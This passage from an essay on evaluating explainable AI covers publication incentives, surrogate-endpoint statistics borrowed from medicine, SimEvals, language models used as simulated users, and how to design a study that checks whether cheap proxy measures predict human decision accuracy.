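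Probably few researchers choose ratings because they have done this calculation. According to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, nearly nine in ten quantitative user studies reported no power analysis. Ratings could still spread because studies that use them are more likely to produce a clear result to publish. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which selection for publication spreads weaker research methods without deliberate misconduct. The model is about science in general, so it shows only that this could happen in explainable AI.

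### What gets published

Researchers can publish a new explanation method at leading machine learning conferences without testing it on people. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed new methods and 11% claimed a user study. Even if all the user studies were in papers proposing new methods, about 86% of the papers proposing new methods had none. Many papers relied instead on functional metrics, most often tests of faithfulness.

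Papers with weak human evaluations also get published. Suh and colleagues found some in which people compared the new method's explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

People who use these methods may not demand better evidence. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 18 chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten cited rigorous research. A method can therefore become popular without evidence that it improves decisions.

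This evidence doesn't show that a decision study hurts a paper's chances of acceptance. Testing that would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones, but the surveys cover only public papers.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives the most direct account of the incentives in explainable AI. It was written by an Oregon State University team that took part in a US defence research programme on the subject. The team writes that publishing culture in computer science often discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain nothing new. By contrast, it says, failed late-stage drug trials still get published. This overstates the difference, since some drug trials also go unpublished, but the complaint about novelty is plausible.

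Pičulin and colleagues likewise call on the AI community to value good user studies more. Their review of 607 papers documents weaknesses in existing studies, but it can't show whether a lack of recognition caused those weaknesses.

Researchers have published null results on decisions, including those from the second fraud study and the experiment on persuasive explanations. A user study can also be a paper's main contribution, as it was in about half of the 52 publications covered by *How explainable AI affects human performance*. In the rest, it was an addition to a technical innovation. But nobody knows how many null results researchers never wrote up or couldn't publish.

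There is little direct evidence on publication incentives. Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues gave publication and career effects low ratings, which is slight evidence against these incentives being a major cause. Some individuals felt the pressure strongly, though, and one interviewee's mentors opposed any work with human subjects.

Hertzmann (2023) writes in *The Curse of Performative User Studies* that reviewers of artistic tools in computer graphics ask for a user study whether or not they like the paper. This is one person's account of another field. But if reviewers of explainable AI ask for a user study without saying what it should measure, a short questionnaire is the easiest way to satisfy them. Pressure to test explanations on people could then produce more ratings but few more tests of people's decisions.

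### When a cheap test makes sense

Cheap tests are useful for screening early ideas. The Oregon State team wanted to try thousands of combinations of settings for its method and said that showing each version to users would be too slow. Testing 1,000 combinations on 80 people each, at $5 per person, would also cost $400,000. Even if none of the combinations had a real effect, about 50 would differ significantly from a baseline by chance.

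In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta and colleagues warn that testing on users too early can also lead researchers to abandon a good idea because its first version is poor. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that researchers usually postpone user studies until a system is a late prototype, because of the cost. These are good reasons to delay testing whether a system improves users' decisions, but researchers still need that test before they can claim it does.

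Suitable decision tasks can also be hard to find. The Oregon State team asked people without expertise in molecular biology to classify images of breast cancer cells, expecting this to be difficult. After a brief learning period, the participants did almost as well as the AI, so explanations had little room to help. On a task with similar-looking seagulls, explanations raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. Because it found suitable tasks hard to find, the team suggested using forward simulation instead, with several models of different quality.

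Some methods have no agreed decision task because their inventors never defined one. Jessica Hullman observes that many papers, perhaps most, don't clearly specify what task an explanation should help with. This explains why the researchers didn't score decisions, but it is a weak excuse if they also claim their method helps people decide.

Ethics limits some trials too. A hospital shouldn't let an untested explanation influence real patients' treatment for the sake of a trial. But the fraud analysts reviewed past transactions and the radiologists diagnosed published cases, so their mistakes put nobody at risk. Ethical concerns are therefore a better reason to avoid early live trials than to avoid scoring decisions altogether.

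Other methods aren't meant to support decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on models' internals from their criticism when its main goal is scientific understanding. This exemption could cover a sizeable share of papers at machine learning conferences, since 19% of the 617 sampled papers were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. However, 76% of the sample demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit, so many papers make claims that a test with users could check.

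### Proposals to change reviewing

Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Their checklist asks whether a paper:

- defines its goal precisely
- makes claims that an experiment could refute
- tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model
- describes a concrete use
- tests the method with people in the intended setting, or uses a validated substitute if that isn't possible.

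Suh and colleagues want reviewers to challenge papers that claim explainability with little or no evidence. Some researchers object that human participants are biased or unrepresentative. Suh and colleagues reply that the same is true of the datasets machine learning researchers routinely use as benchmarks.

Other proposals would take authors much less work. Hullman and her co-authors argue that every new method should come with a task it is meant to improve and an account of how people would use the explanation. Reviewers could ask for both without requiring a study with participants, and they would quickly spot papers that don't identify a decision the explanation is meant to support.

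*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form on which authors record how they measured an explanation's quality and when that measurement is valid. Reviewers could require the form, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. Authors who had collected only satisfaction ratings could still fill it in honestly, so the form would make weak evidence easier to spot but wouldn't necessarily lead to stronger evidence.

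Stricter requirements could backfire by encouraging the "human-washing" that Bo and colleagues warn against, in which researchers include participants superficially to make their work look valid. They recommend that funders allow for the higher cost of human research and that universities offer more training and joint supervision across disciplines. If explainable AI researchers face the same barriers as the researchers surveyed, money and training may help more than new review rules. None of these proposals comes with evidence that it would change what researchers measure. A conference could begin to test this by requiring authors to name a decision task and comparing how many papers score decisions before and after the change.

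## How to check whether a cheaper test predicts decisions

If a cheaper test reliably predicted which explanations improve decisions, researchers wouldn't need to score decisions in every study. Medical statisticians have worked on this kind of problem for decades. Trials that wait for patients to relapse or die are slow, so doctors often use a surrogate endpoint instead, an easily measured outcome such as blood pressure.

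The methods below come from that work. Here, each explanation is a treatment, decision accuracy is the outcome that matters, and a cheaper measure is the surrogate. The examples use simulation accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to trust ratings and functional metrics.

### The surrogate paradox

A trial tested two drugs that suppress certain irregular heartbeats, encainide and flecainide, on 1,498 heart attack survivors. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial ended early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with a placebo. The drugs had seemed likely to save lives because people with those irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease.

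Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate and people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. An explanation would fit this pattern if it helped people predict the model but lowered their decision accuracy, even though people who predict the model well usually decide well.

### Prentice's criterion

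In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to serve also as a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this through four conditions, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists. For explanations, they become:

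1. The explanation changes decision accuracy.
2. The explanation changes simulation accuracy.
3. Decision accuracy depends on simulation accuracy.
4. Among people with the same simulation accuracy, decision accuracy doesn't depend on which explanation they saw.

If *Z* is the explanation, *S* is simulation accuracy and *T* is decision accuracy, the fourth condition is:

**P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)**

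This condition is demanding because the explanation's whole effect on decisions has to come from helping people predict the model. An explanation that persuades people to follow the model without teaching them anything about it would not meet it. The first condition is also hard to meet, since many explanations have no detectable effect on decisions.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion can produce the paradox. Suppose people who correctly predict 60% of the model's outputs get 60% of their decisions right, and those who predict 80% get 80% right, but those who predict 90% get only 76% right because they have started to reason like the model and share its mistakes.

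With an old explanation, half the users correctly predict 60% of the model's outputs and half predict 80%. Average simulation accuracy and average decision accuracy are both 70%. A new explanation raises the better half to 90% and leaves the other half at 60%, so average simulation accuracy rises to 75%. Decision accuracy falls to 68%, even though all four conditions hold and better predictors still make better decisions on average.

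### Why correlation between people is not enough

It would be simpler to give the same people both tasks and check whether those who predict the model well also decide well, but this can mislead. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. Low-risk patients tend to have better results on the surrogate measure and survive longer, so the two outcomes can be correlated even if a treatment's effects on them are unrelated. Similarly, careful participants could be good at both predicting the model and making decisions, whichever explanation they see.

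Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example that shows how strong this misleading correlation can be. Restated for explanations, a new explanation adds one point to everyone's simulation score and takes one point off their decision score. Careful people score α points higher on both. Half the participants are careful, half see the new explanation, and each score also has random variation with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between the two scores is then:

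**correlation = (α² − 1) ÷ (α² + 5)**

If α is 10, the correlation is 99 ÷ 105, or 0.94. A researcher could find a correlation this high and still misjudge the explanation, which makes decisions worse for both careful and careless people.

### Comparing effects across many designs

A more direct test compares many treatments to see whether those that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Medical statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy, because each randomised trial supplies one pair of effects. They often summarise the result as R², the share of variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for.

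Buyse and colleagues describe two surrogates in breast cancer that predicted individual patients' outcomes equally well but differed in how well they predicted treatment effects across trials. One was a complete response, meaning that no cancer remains after the drugs given before surgery. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). The other surrogate was survival without the disease returning, used to predict overall survival for a different group of treatments. Its trial-level R² was 0.85 across eight trials.

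The same thing could happen in explainable AI, as an invented example with five explanation designs shows. Half the users are careful and half hurried, and the careful users score 20 points higher on both tasks.

| Design | Simulation accuracy (hurried, careful) | Effect on simulation | Decision accuracy (hurried, careful) | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50%, 70% | – | 60%, 80% | – |
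| A | 62%, 82% | +12 | 58%, 78% | −2 |
| B | 59%, 79% | +9 | 63%, 83% | +3 |
| C | 56%, 76% | +6 | 60%, 80% | 0 |
| D | 53%, 73% | +3 | 65%, 85% | +5 |
| E | 50%, 70% | 0 | 57%, 77% | −3 |

In every row, the users who simulate better also decide better. With equal numbers in each group, the correlation across all users is 0.88. But the correlation between the two columns of effects is exactly zero, so a design's effect on simulation does not predict its effect on decisions.

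Xu and colleagues propose judging a surrogate by the choices it leads to. Their measures are meant for choosing which patients to treat, but they also work for choosing a design. A team that picked the design that did best on simulation would choose A, and its users would make 68% of decisions correctly. That is seven percentage points lower than with D, two lower than with no explanation, and 2.6 lower than the average from picking one of the five at random.

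These numbers are the designs' true effects. A real study would have only estimates, and five designs would be far too few. Even without measurement error, a correlation of zero across five designs is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.88 to 0.88. The simulations in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* show the same problem for a good surrogate. With a true trial-level R² of 0.90 and five trials of 60 patients, the typical 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.00. Increasing each trial to 300 patients raised the lower end only to 0.50.

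A strong link between a proxy and the outcome it stands in for can also weaken as treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.98 between effects on survival without the disease getting worse and effects on overall survival, from a time when patients had few other treatments to try next. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Similarly, a link measured with feature attributions might not hold for explanations that a language model writes.

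### The same test for language-model evaluations

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026) extends this test to the evaluation of language models. Companies often score a product's outputs offline, before release, and use the scores to decide which changes to make. Schultzberg asks whether a change's effect on the offline score predicts its effect on real users in a randomised experiment, and also proves that a surrogate can satisfy either Prentice's criterion or trial-level surrogacy without satisfying the other.

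Measurement error makes a surrogate look worse than it is. If the errors in the two effects are unrelated, then:

**observed R² = reliability of surrogate effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²**

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. In Schultzberg's running example, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 is measured as 0.24. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the known error from the measured variation.

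Explanation studies would need this correction too. A study of the size described in the previous section, with about 80 people per group making 24 decisions each, would measure an explanation's effect on decision accuracy with a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the designs' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability would be 4 ÷ (4 + 4.6), or 0.47. Even a perfect surrogate, measured without error, would then appear to have an R² of 0.47.

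Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. To be 90% sure that a new headline would increase clicks, the rating would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the method, every headline would need to be tested on readers. The link may be weak because a clear headline leaves readers with less reason to click. The example mainly shows that the method can detect when a surrogate isn't good enough.

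### SimEvals

Software can also stand in for the participants. In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced SimEvals, which test whether a program can learn to answer a study's questions from what participants would see. The method has three steps:

1. **Build the data.** The researcher collects many examples of the display, such as the details of a case and its explanation, and pairs each with the correct answer to the study's question.
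2. **Train a program.** A machine learning model learns to give the correct answer from the display. The researcher trains a separate one for each type of explanation.
3. **Test it on new cases.** If the program is more accurate with one explanation than with another, that display probably contains more useful information.

The score measures information that a program can extract from the display, not whether people would notice, understand or trust it. Chen and colleagues say the score shouldn't replace a study with people, and suggest using it to choose which explanations are worth testing.

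Chen and colleagues compared SimEvals with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results from Hase and Bansal. In the second, people judged whether increasing one feature would increase the model's output. In the third, they judged whether the model's training data contained a particular error. Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people for each condition in the second and third tasks. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the condition without an explanation, using the program's results with the most data. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, which makes it easier to explain.

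| Task | Explanation | Program's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | +11.3 | +11.2 |
| Forward simulation | Anchor | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | +39.4 | +20.8 |
| Effect of increasing a feature | SHAP | +4.6 | −7.2 |
| Effect of increasing a feature | GAM | +3.2 | −2.9 |
| Finding a data error | SHAP | +32.7 | +26.7 |
| Finding a data error | GAM | +32.7 | +23.7 |
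| Finding a data error | LIME | +8.6 | +7.3 |

The two columns of gains are strongly correlated (r = 0.91, R² = 0.82), and the program identified the explanations that helped people most in each task. However, the eight results aren't independent, because explanations for the same task share a control group. Chen and colleagues also left out three of Hase and Bansal's methods because they hadn't outperformed the standard ones. Including them would have tested whether the program could also recognise explanations that don't help.

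The size of the program's gain doesn't reliably predict how well people will do. With LIME, the program was almost always right about the effect of increasing a feature, while people were right 69% of the time. In the same task, SHAP and GAM gave the program small gains, but people's accuracy dropped, although those drops could be due to chance.

All three tasks are also about the model or its data, so the results support using SimEvals to predict how well people answer questions about a model. They don't show that SimEvals predict decisions about the world.

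### SimEvals for fraud decisions

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared SimEvals with analysts' real decisions in the second fraud study, in which Amarasinghe and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. Each program learned from 1,000 transactions and then judged the 500 that analysts had reviewed in the matching condition. The researchers scored both programs and analysts by percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The table also shows the regret from using the original fraud model alone.

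| What the program and analysts saw | Fraud model alone | Program | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation significantly reduced regret for the programs or the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this agreement as initial evidence for using SimEvals before a user study. But two noisy studies can easily both show no significant effect, whether or not one predicts the other. The rankings also differed. Analysts had the lowest regret with the score alone and the programs had the lowest with TreeInterpreter, but each of these ranked third for the other group. None of these differences is reliable enough to be strong evidence against SimEvals either.

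LIME came last in both columns, perhaps mostly because of the transactions it was tested on. Each condition used different transactions, and the fraud model alone also did worst on the ones used for LIME. If those were harder or more expensive to get wrong, programs and analysts would both have done worse on them with any explanation. A validation study should use the same cases for every explanation, or assign cases at random for each participant, so that differences between cases aren't mistaken for agreement between the cheaper test and people's decisions.

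The programs were no better than the fraud model's score at predicting what analysts would decide on a particular transaction. Martin and colleagues measured this as the chance that a program gives a higher fraud score to a transaction that an analyst judged fraudulent than to one the analyst didn't. The programs achieved between 0.68 and 0.73 and the fraud model between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

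SimEvals may still be useful for finding ideas to test. Martin and colleagues gave the programs only the score and the explanation, without the transaction details. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, rose slightly with SHAP and rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A shorter display might save analysts time without losing much information, but only a test with analysts could show whether they would decide as well with it.

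### Language models as simulated users

A SimEval program needs many labelled examples, whereas a language model can read an explanation straight away. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate people in a forward simulation task. It tested concept-based explanations, which describe a model's outputs using broader ideas, such as "dentistry", that researchers extract from the model's internal activity.

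The language model first receives a description of the task, sometimes with an overview of which concepts matter for each answer. It then receives example texts with the other model's outputs and, in some versions, an explanation of each output. Finally, it predicts the other model's outputs for new texts that come with no explanations.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, slightly more than Buçinca and colleagues paid one person to make food decisions. Poché's team also ran a smaller set with two Gemini models, and all three language models ranked the same explanation method first and put the same two methods near the bottom.

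That consistency doesn't show that people would produce the same ranking. Language models learn from similar text and may share habits, so three of them can agree and still be wrong about people. Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that a human ranking would match. Their results give another reason for caution, because explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini saw the real names of the answers, such as "surgeon". They helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

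In September 2026, an overlapping team examined this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Like Hase and Bansal, Poché and colleagues chose test texts so that always giving the true answer would score only 50%. But on several datasets, language models scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, without examples or explanations. To score 70%, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the mistakes of the model it is predicting. It can apparently do this by attempting the task itself and making many of the same mistakes.

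Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For the answer "dentist", one method listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that answer. Both methods led to the same average scores for the group of professions that included dentists. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the other model generally lowered its score.

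Hiding the names of the answers prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then score well by revealing which label stands for which answer. This is how the dummy explanation described earlier scored higher than every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind, along with unfamiliar tasks, several language models and more cases that the explained model gets wrong. Explanations helped more on difficult tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger ones might use explanations better, or they might be even better at solving the task without them.

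Even a language model that simulated people perfectly in this task would only predict another proxy measure. Suppose explanations' effects on the language model's score correlate at 0.8 with their effects on people's simulation accuracy, and these correlate at 0.8 with their effects on decisions. If nothing else connects the language model's score to decisions, the overall correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the R² is only 0.41. Comparing the language model's scores directly with people's decisions would be more informative.

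### What a usable validation study would contain

None of the studies described so far is enough to validate a proxy measure for decisions. Buçinca and colleagues compared two explanations on one task. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets but didn't score decisions about the world. A usable study would need to compare more explanations on more than one task, and score both the proxy and the decisions.

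Ten explanation designs per task would be a reasonable start. If the true correlation were 0.8, ten designs on one task would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. Combining three tasks with the same underlying correlation would narrow this to about 0.59 to 0.91, before allowing for measurement error. The designs should include different types, such as examples, rules and feature attributions, plus a sham explanation. Researchers should also report the correlation without the sham, because a measure that only separates sensible explanations from nonsense won't help a team choose between two sensible ones.

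For each design, researchers should measure the effects on the proxy and on decision accuracy, both relative to no explanation. Different people should do the simulation and decision tasks. If the same people did both, a group that happened to contain many careful people would score well on both, which would create a false link between the effects. Doing one task could also change how people approach the other. Ratings can come from the people making decisions, but researchers should collect them at the end and check for the same false link. Researchers can also test SimEvals and language-model simulators on the same designs at little extra cost.

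The AI in the study should make mistakes about as often as it would in real use. Researchers should draw these mistakes from a large pool of the model's actual errors, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. They should also report people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because a proxy measure might predict how often people accept good advice but not how often they catch mistakes.

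The tasks should differ in ways that could change the result, such as whether people or the AI do better alone. Researchers should calculate the correlation within each task before combining the tasks. In Schultzberg's example, effects are unrelated within each of two groups, but combining the groups gives an R² of 0.81. A stricter test would use two tasks to predict which designs will improve decisions on a third.

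Testing ten designs and a control on each of three tasks, with 80 people per group for each measure, would require 5,280 people. At the rates Buçinca and colleagues paid, this would cost about $18,500 before fees. Although that is expensive for one study, it is a small cost for a field that could reuse the result. A study of this size would be practical only with crowd workers, so researchers would still need to test a few of the designs on professionals.

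The study should also set a standard for success in advance, such as how much decision accuracy a team would accept losing by choosing designs with the cheaper test. A team that adopts the test should still measure decisions for a random sample of the designs it accepts and rejects. Schultzberg points out that once people rely on a surrogate, they stop collecting the results that would show if it no longer worked.
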